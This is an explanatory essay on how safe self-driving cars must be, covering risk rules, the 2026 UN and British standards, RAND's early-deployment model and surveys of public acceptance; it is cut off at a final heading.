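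**Globally at least as good**, a translation of the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use. As long as human drivers are the only comparison, the rule is very close to positive risk balance. It becomes stricter once a good self-driving fleet exists. A newcomer with half the injury crash rate of human drivers on Waymo's streets would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, against Waymo's 0.67. It would have a positive risk balance but be much worse than the best existing system. The rule protects the public from a decline in safety, but it could also keep out competitors whose cars would still save lives.

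**Minimum endogenous mortality** is based on the lowest death rate of any age group, not on a comparison with human drivers. That rate, found among older children and young teenagers, is conventionally set at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death.

In 2025, American road deaths came to about 10.8 per 100,000 people, nearly eleven times the limit of 1 per 100,000. If self-driving cars replaced all human driving, travel stayed the same, and deaths fell by 80 percent, about 7,300 people would die each year instead of 36,640. That is still 2.2 per 100,000, so the cars would fail the rule despite saving more than 29,000 lives a year. To pass, they would have to cut deaths by 91 percent. In Great Britain, where people drive less and more safely, a 58 percent cut would be enough.

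The same rule is far too lenient for a small fleet if the deaths are averaged over everyone in its cities. Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, so at ten times the human fatality rate they would kill about 22 people annually. In a population of 10 million, that is 0.22 per 100,000, well within the limit. Applying the rule to the most frequent passengers would make it stricter, but the result would still depend on how much people use the cars as well as how safely the cars drive. The rule is more useful as a long-term target for a whole transport system than as a test for licensing a new car.

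**As low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) requires a maker to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. In symbols, a safety measure is required if

cost < d × (deaths prevented × value of preventing a death)

where d is a factor greater than 1 that tips the balance towards safety. Suppose an extra sensor costs $1,000 and lowers a car's fatality rate from 0.5 to 0.3 per 100 million miles. Over a working life of 300,000 miles it would prevent 0.0006 deaths, at a cost of about $1.7 million per death prevented. If society would pay $10 million to prevent a death, the maker must fit the sensor, even though the car is already much safer than an average driver without it. This rule deals directly with danger by design, because it examines whether a safer option was available at a reasonable price. Its weakness is that makers know the costs much better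 than regulators do.

The **absence of unreasonable risk** rule sets no numerical limit. It applies to each hazard as well as to the total, so a car with a good average safety record can still fail because of a known and avoidable danger. Uber's test software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it would have failed this rule even before it hurt anyone. However, "unreasonable" is vague. In practice it means whatever engineers, regulators and courts will not accept, and makers may only learn what that is after a crash.

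These rules can be combined. A limit on total harm rules out a car that does well in every test but crashes too often in practice, and a check on each hazard rules out a car with a good average but one serious fault. Koopman and Widen argue for this kind of combination, and treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient.

### The United Nations regulations of June 2026

International law now combines them too. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two regulations because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.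 The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

The main principle of the draft global regulation is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Department for Transport quotes the text of the UN Regulation, which presents the human comparison "as a general concept" and gives no crash rate.

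Makers have to show in several ways that they meet the principle. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a recorder for safety data in each car and continuous monitoring once the cars are in use. Makers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

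A fixed test would be easier to apply than a safety case, but makers could tune their cars to it, and no list of tests covers everything that happens on a road. A safety case can deal with the dangers specific to a particular car, but its quality depends on the company that writes it and on officials skilled enough to find the gaps.

The rules also give makers some choice in how they define the competent and careful driver. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance that would have makers explain how they apply the definition (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could use a reference driver, as Waymo does, or a list of behaviours. Two cars could then meet the same legal standard using different benchmarks, which would make it hard to tell which is safer.

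UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the UN Regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months from the treaty notice to object (United Nations, 2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

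### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole road network. Self-driving cars could meet the first aim without making the roads safer overall, for example if cheap driverless rides drew many people away from trains.

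Before the Act, the two official bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain consulted on three possible standards. A self-driving car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The two bodies recommended that ministers choose the standard.

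On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Its ten draft principles describe what such driving involves:

1. obeying traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules
2. keeping control of the vehicle at all times
3. predicting, detecting and responding to hazards
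4. adapting to road and weather conditions
5. behaving predictably
6. improving road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interacting safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interacting safely with the emergency services
9. driving autonomously only within the system's design limits
10. taking account of the particular place where the car drives.

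Under the tenth principle, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A maker that only compared its cars with the national crash rate would not meet the principle.

The department gives several reasons for not setting a standard higher than the careful and competent driver. That driver is already better than the average. Nobody has defined a higher standard in a way officials could measure, and the behaviours people suggested for one mostly matched those they suggested for careful and competent driving. A British standard above the UN's would also add to makers' work and delay the cars, along with any reduction in deaths they bring.

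It also rejects a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and police records are unreliable in some areas. Crash figures also arrive too late, because officials must decide whether to approve the cars before many are on the road. These are strong reasons against a target for deaths, but weaker ones against a target for less severe crashes after approval, because such crashes are much more common.

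The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never tire and can sense more than people, and that it implied the government accepted the present number of deaths. Suggested alternatives included making the cars ten times safer than human drivers. Several respondents also expected the public to demand more of machines.

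Others objected that the standard is undefined. A few pointed out that British courts have never set an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, so case law does not define careful driving either. One proposal was to require reactions faster than 1.6 seconds, which respondents said courts regard as reasonable for a human driver. That would be easy to test, but careful driving also includes things like slowing down before reaching a row of parked vans, so that the driver may never need to react quickly.

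Companies and others who opposed a higher standard warned that it would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer firms entering the market. One respondent feared that overcautious cars would annoy other drivers and lead them to take risks. The industry has an obvious interest in a lower bar, but its concern about delay is valid if the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests.

The weakest step in the government's reasoning is its expectation that the roads will become safer overall if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver. That is plausible for ordinary driving. But a self-driving car can behave well in every situation an examiner thinks of and still fail in one that no human driver would find difficult, and thousands of cars may share the fault. The Act partly guards against this by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet and report on both aims every year. The ten principles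 do not cover security against attackers, because the department plans to deal with it in other rules.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union had a similar standard before the UN vote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. Op den Camp and de Gelder quote its requirement that the system be free from "unreasonable risk" and its comparison with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". They say that turning these words into numbers remains an open research problem.

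American law also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but in its rules on defects. Goodall explains that NHTSA must order a maker to fix any defect that creates such a risk of crashes, injury or death, even if the car meets every technical standard. When Goodall reviewed the rules in 2021, no federal or state regulation banned a self-driving car for exceeding a set crash rate. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permits.

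The United States supported the UN's work, and its representative said in January 2026 that the country was proud of it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked the public for views on the draft global regulation to help form the government's position. The regulation becomes American law only if the United States adopts it through its own procedures.

The practical difference between the EU and American rules is who has to prove what, and when. In the EU, a maker must convince an authority that its car has no unreasonable risk before the authority approves it. Under American federal law, a maker can certify that its car meets the existing standards and put it on the road, and to force a recall, NHTSA must show that a defect is unreasonably dangerous. For a company with a long record like Waymo's, regulators under both systems may well reach the same verdict. The difference matters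 most for a newcomer with few driverless miles, because the EU requires it to make its case from tests, while American regulators may learn of a fault only from crashes.

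## Should self-driving cars be allowed as soon as they are slightly safer than people?

A strict safety standard keeps dangerous self-driving cars off the road, but it can also delay cars that already drive somewhat better than people, and human drivers go on killing people during the delay. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many deaths waiting would cause. They concluded that Americans should be able to use self-driving cars once they are moderately safer than human drivers.

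### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which would let consumers use self-driving cars once the cars are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

Their model, documented in Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), does not predict how the technology will develop. The user supplies the assumptions:

- how fast travel would grow without self-driving cars
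- how much safer ordinary cars become
- when people adopt self-driving cars, and how many do
- how much extra travel the cars cause
- how safe the cars are at first and later on
- whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements.

The model then gives the number of deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 possible futures.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting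 delays nearly perfect cars by five years in this example, from 2035 to 2040. Most of the difference in lives saved therefore comes from starting adoption 20 years later, not from slower improvement in safety.

Across the 500 futures, the 10 percent policy nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term. At best, waiting saved about as many lives as early deployment. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts the advantage at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The passages it quotes from the study give a higher long-term figure of more than half a million lives in many cases.

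Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work, which other researchers reviewed before publication.

### When waiting costs lives

A much smaller model shows which assumptions matter most. In each decade,

lives saved = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of all miles × reduction in the death rate

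Suppose that human drivers would cause 400,000 deaths per decade, close to the American level, and that total travel stays the same. Each cell below gives the self-driving cars' share of miles, how much safer they are than human drivers, and the lives they save.

| Policy | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Years 31–40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 5%, 10% safer: 2,000 | 20%, 50% safer: 40,000 | 50%, 90% safer: 180,000 | 80%, 90% safer: 288,000 | 510,000 |
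| Wait 20 years for 90% safer cars | 0 | 0 | 5%, 90% safer: 18,000 | 20%, 90% safer: 72,000 | 90,000 |
| Wait 10 years for 90% safer cars | 0 | 5%, 90% safer: 18,000 | 20%, 90% safer: 72,000 | 50%, 90% safer: 180,000 | 270,000 |
| Wait 10 years, then catch up at once | 0 | 20%, 90% safer: 72,000 | 50%, 90% safer: 180,000 | 80%, 90% safer: 288,000 | 540,000 |

Waiting is better only in the last row, which assumes that engineers make the cars nearly perfect in ten years without deploying them, and that the public then adopts them as if they had been on sale all along. Kalra and Groves considered such rapid improvement without wide deployment implausible.

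Cars that are only 10 percent safer than human drivers account for just 2,000 of the 510,000 lives saved in the first row. The rest depend on later cars being much better and much more common, so the case for deploying the early cars rests almost entirely on whether they lead to those later ones. If the early cars are cheap enough to increase their users' travel by more than 11 percent, they save no lives themselves.

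### Do the cars need deployment to improve?

RAND argues that the software learns from varied roads, weather and traffic, so a larger fleet improves faster. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra comparing the cars to new human drivers, whom we license at a fairly low standard because they need time on the road to become good.

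Waymo passed the 75 percent mark for injury crashes without wide deployment, which casts doubt on the need for a large fleet. Its cars had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles. Even now, the 200 million miles they drive each year are only about 0.006 percent of American driving.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that Waymo did not reach its level of safety by simulation alone. Brad Templeton, who once worked on the project at Google, notes in *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* that it had driven well over 10 million miles on public roads by the time he wrote, and test cars then nearly always had a safety driver. The fall in Waymo's rate of airbag crashes would also be expected if the cars were still learning from real driving, although better simulation could have had the same effect.

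Real roads also expose faults that nobody thinks to simulate. In the discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman describes a widely used computer vision system that often failed to detect people in high-visibility yellow clothing. But Koopman's team found this fault by testing the system on video, without putting anyone at risk.

Templeton defends road testing by arguing that a small fleet can learn to drive and its software can then go into millions of cars, which is impossible with human learners. If he is right, the case for mass deployment is weaker, because a country could start with a few hundred cars and expand once they are clearly safer than people. In the small model, this would give up at most the 2,000 lives saved in the first decade, as long as later adoption did not slow down. It could slow down, because factories, repair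 depots and public familiarity also take years to build. That is a better argument for starting early than the software's need for driving experience.

### Extra risk now for more safety later

Widen objects to putting cars on the road in the hope that they will become safe later. He calls this a "losses now, gains later" justification and says it looks a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. Koopman and Widen say it transfers risk from future road users to present ones, an ethically controversial choice that Widen also discusses in *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023). A passenger can accept the risk by getting into the car, but a pedestrian has no such choice. *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* states the underlying principle that it is generally wrong to impose a hazard on people without their knowledge or consent.

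Templeton replies that all driving puts people at risk without their consent. We let teenagers drive, and we let pizza chains send cars across town to deliver hot dinners, without asking pedestrians. He accepts that it is wrong to kill some people to save others, but thinks that testing means taking small risks to save lives, which we usually approve of.

He supports this with a calculation in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. If self-driving cars will eventually halve the world's road deaths, each day of delay adds about 1.5 billion micromorts, or 1,500 expected deaths. He puts the risk from all the prototypes at 100,000 micromorts over 10 million miles of testing, even if they were "grossly unsafe drivers". This estimate is mistakenly low, because it works out to 0.01 micromorts per mile, slightly below his own figure of 0.013 for American human drivers.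 Prototypes ten times as dangerous as people would add 1.3 million micromorts, or 1.3 expected deaths. His conclusion still holds with the corrected figure, provided that delaying testing by a day delays the cars by a day everywhere in the world.

The objection from consent is much weaker if the cars are safer than human drivers from the start. Present road users as a whole then face less risk, so there is no overall sacrifice to justify by future benefits, though some groups might still be worse off. All three RAND policies meet this condition in theory.

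Nobody can verify a 10 percent improvement in advance. Confirming it from deaths alone would take about 54 billion miles of driving, so a regulator would have to rely on tests and less severe crashes. If these made a car look twice as safe as it is, a car that seemed 10 percent safer than human drivers would kill 80 percent more people per mile than they do, while one that seemed 80 percent safer would still be 60 percent safer. This kind of uncertainty is one reason Koopman wants the cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than people. RAND also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

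A 10 percent margin could also disappear as human drivers become safer, and Koopman points out that automatic emergency braking is already making them safer.

### Cars that are worse than people at first

Lives saved over 40 years could also justify a car that is worse than human drivers at first. If the first-decade cars in the small model were twice as deadly as people, they would kill 20,000 more people than human drivers would. Early deployment would still save a total of 488,000 lives over 40 years, far more than the 90,000 saved by waiting 20 years. Koopman and Widen ask how much to discount future benefits, which are distant and may never arrive. Discounting each life by 3 percent per year reduces the totals to about 197,000 and 34,000, so the total for early deployment is still much larger. A reader who thinks that no company may knowingly cause those 20,000 deaths must therefore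 reject the calculation for some reason other than discounting.

There are good reasons not to allow driverless cars while they are known to be less safe than human drivers. Engineers can improve them under supervision first. The later safety gains from allowing them early are also a forecast by companies that profit from deployment, and the deaths would come first and fall on people who had no say.

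Few people openly defend allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people. Koopman and Widen see this reasoning in the industry's efforts to minimise regulation, but even RAND's mildest policy requires the cars to be 10 percent safer. Templeton says we neither want nor need to accept levels of risk that were previously unacceptable.

His comparison with teenagers would allow cars that drive somewhat worse than the average person. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, responds by imagining a city in which most cars drive like an average 18-year-old. Real 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers, they mature within a few years, and older drivers often compensate for their mistakes. Until the software improved, a city full of such cars could be more dangerous than it is today.

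Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises supporters of the technology, including Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana, for similar reasoning. It likens them to someone who pulls a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The comparison is unfair to a car that already reduces deaths, because some of the people it saves are being saved now. It fits better when the car is worse than human drivers, but even then a government has more than two options. It can require better brakes or lower speed limits while engineers keep working on the car.

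### If one disaster stops everything

Early deployment could also lead to more deaths in the long run, because a shocking crash by a barely safer car might turn the public against all self-driving cars. Groves told Consumer Watchdog's source that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra said that such a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Critics who treat Groves and Kalra's RAND study as a plea for deploying cars that are exactly 10 percent safer leave out these views.

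The RAND model has no separate input for backlash, although a user could represent it as slower adoption. In the small model, if a disaster after ten years stopped deployment for 20 years and the cars then resumed where they left off, they would save 42,000 lives over the 40 years instead of 510,000. The delay would lead to 468,000 more deaths, many times the number that any plausible crash would kill directly.

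Even so, waiting is the better policy only if the risk of a backlash is large. If waiting removed that risk completely, a 20-year wait would save more lives on average only when early deployment had at least a 90 percent chance of causing the backlash. For a ten-year wait, the threshold would be about 51 percent. The true thresholds would be higher, because nearly perfect cars could cause a disaster too.

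So far, a crash has mostly held back only the company responsible. After the death in Tempe, Uber stopped testing and had resumed only limited operations 18 months later. Cruise stopped its driverless service after its crash in 2023. Waymo kept expanding after both crashes. A software fault that killed dozens of people in one morning might well provoke a stronger reaction, which is hard to predict from these two cases.

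In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall says that perhaps the strongest objection to spending time on the ethics of self-driving cars is that lives are lost while the cars are delayed. He replies that acceptable behaviour is critical to earning the public's trust. If he is right, some of the work that seems to delay the cars also makes people more likely to adopt them later.

### Where the dispute still matters

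The choice between RAND's policies now hardly matters for Waymo's taxis on the streets they already serve. Their 82 percent reduction in injury crashes exceeds the 75 percent threshold, and their 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes exceeds the 90 percent threshold, although the record on deaths is still too short. The harm from delay can now be estimated. By Waymo's figures, replacing its cars with human drivers for a year, at about 200 million miles, would mean roughly 620 more injury crashes, 40 of them serious.

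Koopman accepts that once a fleet's overall crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers, the prospect of a lower rate is no reason to delay it. But he insists that the fleet must also meet other conditions, such as obeying traffic laws and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

The dispute continues over new entrants, which have few driverless miles and cannot rely on Waymo's record. Widen complained in 2021 that the stock-market filing of Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, did not make clear whether the company would wait until it had great confidence that its vehicles were safer than human drivers, or deploy them in the hope that they would become so. For such a company, any estimate that its vehicles are "slightly safer" has a wide margin of error, and a small supervised fleet is a cheap way to narrow it.

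**New cities** raise a milder version of the problem. If people in a new city crashed half as often as they do where Waymo operates now, and Waymo's crash rate stayed the same, the reduction in injury crashes would be 64 percent instead of 82. That is still a large benefit, so the main worry is that an unfamiliar hazard, such as heavy snow, would make the cars drive worse.

**Freeways and lorries** are harder to judge from this evidence because Waymo's published comparison leaves out both. Mistakes at freeway speed are more likely to kill, and stopping in the lane, often safe on a city street, can be deadly on a freeway. A loaded lorry needs more room to stop and does more damage in a crash.

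In **countries with safer human drivers**, a self-driving car can be much safer than the average American driver and still increase deaths. A car with half the 2025 American death rate would have 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 percent more than British drivers had in 2024. The car's rate would probably be lower on British roads, but only driving there could show by how much.

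## How much safer does the public want them to be, and should that decide?

The argument for allowing self-driving cars early, when they are slightly safer than human drivers, depends on people riding in them. Surveys suggest that most people would accept a self-driving car only if it were several times as safe as a human driver. Whether regulators should adopt that standard or try to change people's minds depends on why people give those answers.

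### Watching what people do, or asking them

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour, an approach now called revealed preference. Starr compared the accidental deaths technologies cause with their benefits, assuming that society had found an acceptable balance by trial and error. The data suggested that people tolerate far more risk from activities they choose than from hazards imposed on them. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of later work by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, still describes this as a hypothesis.

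Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that a self-driving car is acceptable under Starr's method as soon as it is as safe as human drivers, because it offers at least the same benefits. But the method assumes that society has knowingly accepted today's road deaths, and someone who drives to work because there is no bus has hardly agreed to the risk.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly, an approach called the expressed-preference method. In 1978, they had 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. The participants also rated each one on nine characteristics, which reflected two main dimensions. Dread risk covers hazards that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut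 level. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

If this theory is right, people will tolerate less risk from a driverless taxi than from ordinary driving, which is familiar, feels controllable and kills people a few at a time. The taxi is new, gives its passenger no control and runs the same software as the rest of its fleet.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had hardly changed, but dread mattered more than before. Participants also said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable. For ordinary motor vehicles, the average answer was 4.7 times safer among people who had first thought about benefits and 7.9 times safer among those who had first thought about risks. Participants' answers implied that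 commercial aviation could be slightly riskier and still be acceptable.

Some of these answers are hard to take literally. Participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but wanted almost no change to handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list. The result for cars is still useful because it suggests that people want much safer roads even when humans are driving.

### Four to five times as safe

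Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and randomly assigned each to questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars. The survey gave respondents specific risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, instead of asking them to name a number. They rated each risk "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

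More people accepted a risk when deaths were rarer. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of car, which gave the death rate that any chosen share of people would accept. They then calculated

required safety ratio = accepted death rate with human drivers / accepted death rate with self-driving cars

The ratio was between four and five, although respondents were not asked to give one. When Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, the average ratio for deaths was 5.5, compared with 4.7 in the Chinese data. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4 respectively. The table shows the death rates that half of the respondents accepted.

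| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate at the time | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted with human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted with self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Accepted human rate / accepted self-driving rate | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual rate / accepted self-driving rate | about 38 | 376 |

Liu and colleagues used the Tianjin results to propose two thresholds, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis. Self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. They would be broadly acceptable if they were about a hundred times as safe as current traffic, or about as safe as rail and commercial aviation.

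Most of the hundredfold gap reflects dissatisfaction with road deaths in general, rather than a stricter standard for self-driving cars. Chinese respondents accepted about a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars as from human drivers, but the existing risk from human drivers was already 90 times what they would accept.

It is also doubtful whether people can judge such small numbers. *Risk within reason* notes that people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times as large, and respondents had to judge risks in this range. The ratio of four to five is more reliable, because both groups saw the same numbers and any shared confusion would partly cancel out. But neither sample was representative. In South Korea, for example, interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls.

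Liu, Wang and Vincent then tested the ratio directly by telling 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 out of 10, the same as another group had given an average human taxi driver. But a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.0, so the gap to close was small. The researchers did not test whether a taxi two or three times as safe would have closed it.

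Waymo's cars would meet the lower threshold for injuries, since they are about 5.6 times as safe as their human benchmark for injury crashes and roughly 20 times as safe for serious-injury crashes. They are not close to a hundred times as safe on either measure.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars, using three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. They suspected that people overrate their own driving and show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person.

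In the first study, 1,745 people estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent, twice the reduction that Goodall calculated for an attentive driver. People who rated themselves more highly also wanted self-driving cars to be safer. Only 11 percent would ride in one 10 percent safer than the average driver, the level at which the cars would go on sale under RAND's least strict policy.

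Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93 percent of respondents thought they were at least 10 percent safer than average. Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the average risk. The question also didn't let people say they drove worse than average.

The second study avoided both problems by asking 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. Half of them claimed to be safer than at least 76 percent of drivers, which can be true of only about a quarter of the population.

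Both studies also asked some participants about a human taxi driver instead of a self-driving car. At most levels of safety, fewer people would ride in the self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, but at the lowest levels, slightly more people chose the self-driving car. Shariff and colleagues suggest that these people may be enthusiasts who would try a self-driving car whatever its safety record.

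In the third study, the researchers told about half of 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. The warning lowered the average self-ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. The warned participants also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly.

This result weakens the explanation that people demand so much safety only because they overrate their own driving. People who rate their driving highly tend to demand more, but correcting their opinion does not seem to lower the demand. The demand is also less extreme than it sounds. On average, participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, which is not the same as having 79 percent fewer crashes. They wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, so they would also expect much of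 this safety from a stranger driving them.

### Trust, dread and blame

Liu, Wang and Vincent tested whether dread or distrust explains the rest. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and described both as having the average safety of all human drivers. On a ten-point scale, fear and dread averaged 6.3 for the self-driving car and 4.0 for the human driver, while trust averaged 5.4 for the self-driving car and 6.4 for the human driver. In the statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for people's being less willing to accept the risk, but dread did not. A similar study with 273 Korean students gave the same result.

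Dread did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi, and it explained more of that reluctance than distrust did. Someone can therefore accept that the cars are safe enough to be on the road and still not want to ride in one. These analyses cannot prove what causes what, because the students gave all their ratings in the same questionnaire. Some students may also not have believed that the car was as safe as the researchers said.

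People also react more strongly to harm from something meant to protect them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, whose participants awarded larger damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine that fails 2 percent of the time to one that fails 1 percent of the time and itself causes harm 0.01 percent of the time. Their choice makes sense only if that harm is at least 100 times as bad as being left unprotected. A car advertised as a way to save lives is likely to provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

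The evidence on blame is less one-sided. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which people judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving an ordinary car. But they also cite work by Awad and colleagues, who found that people blame the driver more than the automated car when both make mistakes. The two results are compatible, because people can think a crash is worse when it involves a self-driving car and still hold the driver more responsible. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame for its mistakes, so more of it may fall on the company.

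### Opinion in 2026

British drivers seem to expect self-driving cars to be safer. In a Thatcham Research survey, 67 percent said fewer accidents would be the biggest benefit, but 58 percent planned to wait for the technology to mature before buying one, according to Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026).

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) examined people's reasons in workshops with 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants saw casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed Britain's legal benchmark, the careful and competent driver. Most thought matching the average driver was not good enough. When discussing example crashes, participants rarely accepted any excuse and assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash.

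The share of participants who considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards. The researchers think a graph placing this driver well above the average helped persuade people. Nobody has measured how far above the average such a driver is, so participants were endorsing an idea of high safety rather than a known crash rate. The sample was also small and not meant to represent the country.

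Participants cared a lot about who vouches for the cars' safety. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information from the companies, and one driver in Leicester expected companies to make everything "amazing to get people hooked" and then let standards slip.

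Most drivers considered the majority of British drivers careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, used a representative American survey from 2024 to test whether people who worry about human driving are more favourable to AI drivers. People who were more worried about driving in their area rated AI slightly better as a driver, compared with humans. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating, and the total effect was close to zero. Telling people how badly humans drive may therefore do little to increase support for self-driving cars.

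None of these studies compares cities that have driverless taxis with cities that do not, though there are reasons to expect a difference. Some workshop participants predicted that they would want less proof once the cars were familiar, and one pointed out that people trust planes because of their long history. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon felt comfortable, and sometimes became too trusting. Living with the cars could also make people less tolerant, for example if stalled taxis often blocked their street. A good study would survey the same people before and after the taxis arrived, because a simple comparison between cities would exaggerate the effect of experience if companies choose cities that already welcome them.

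### Saying and riding

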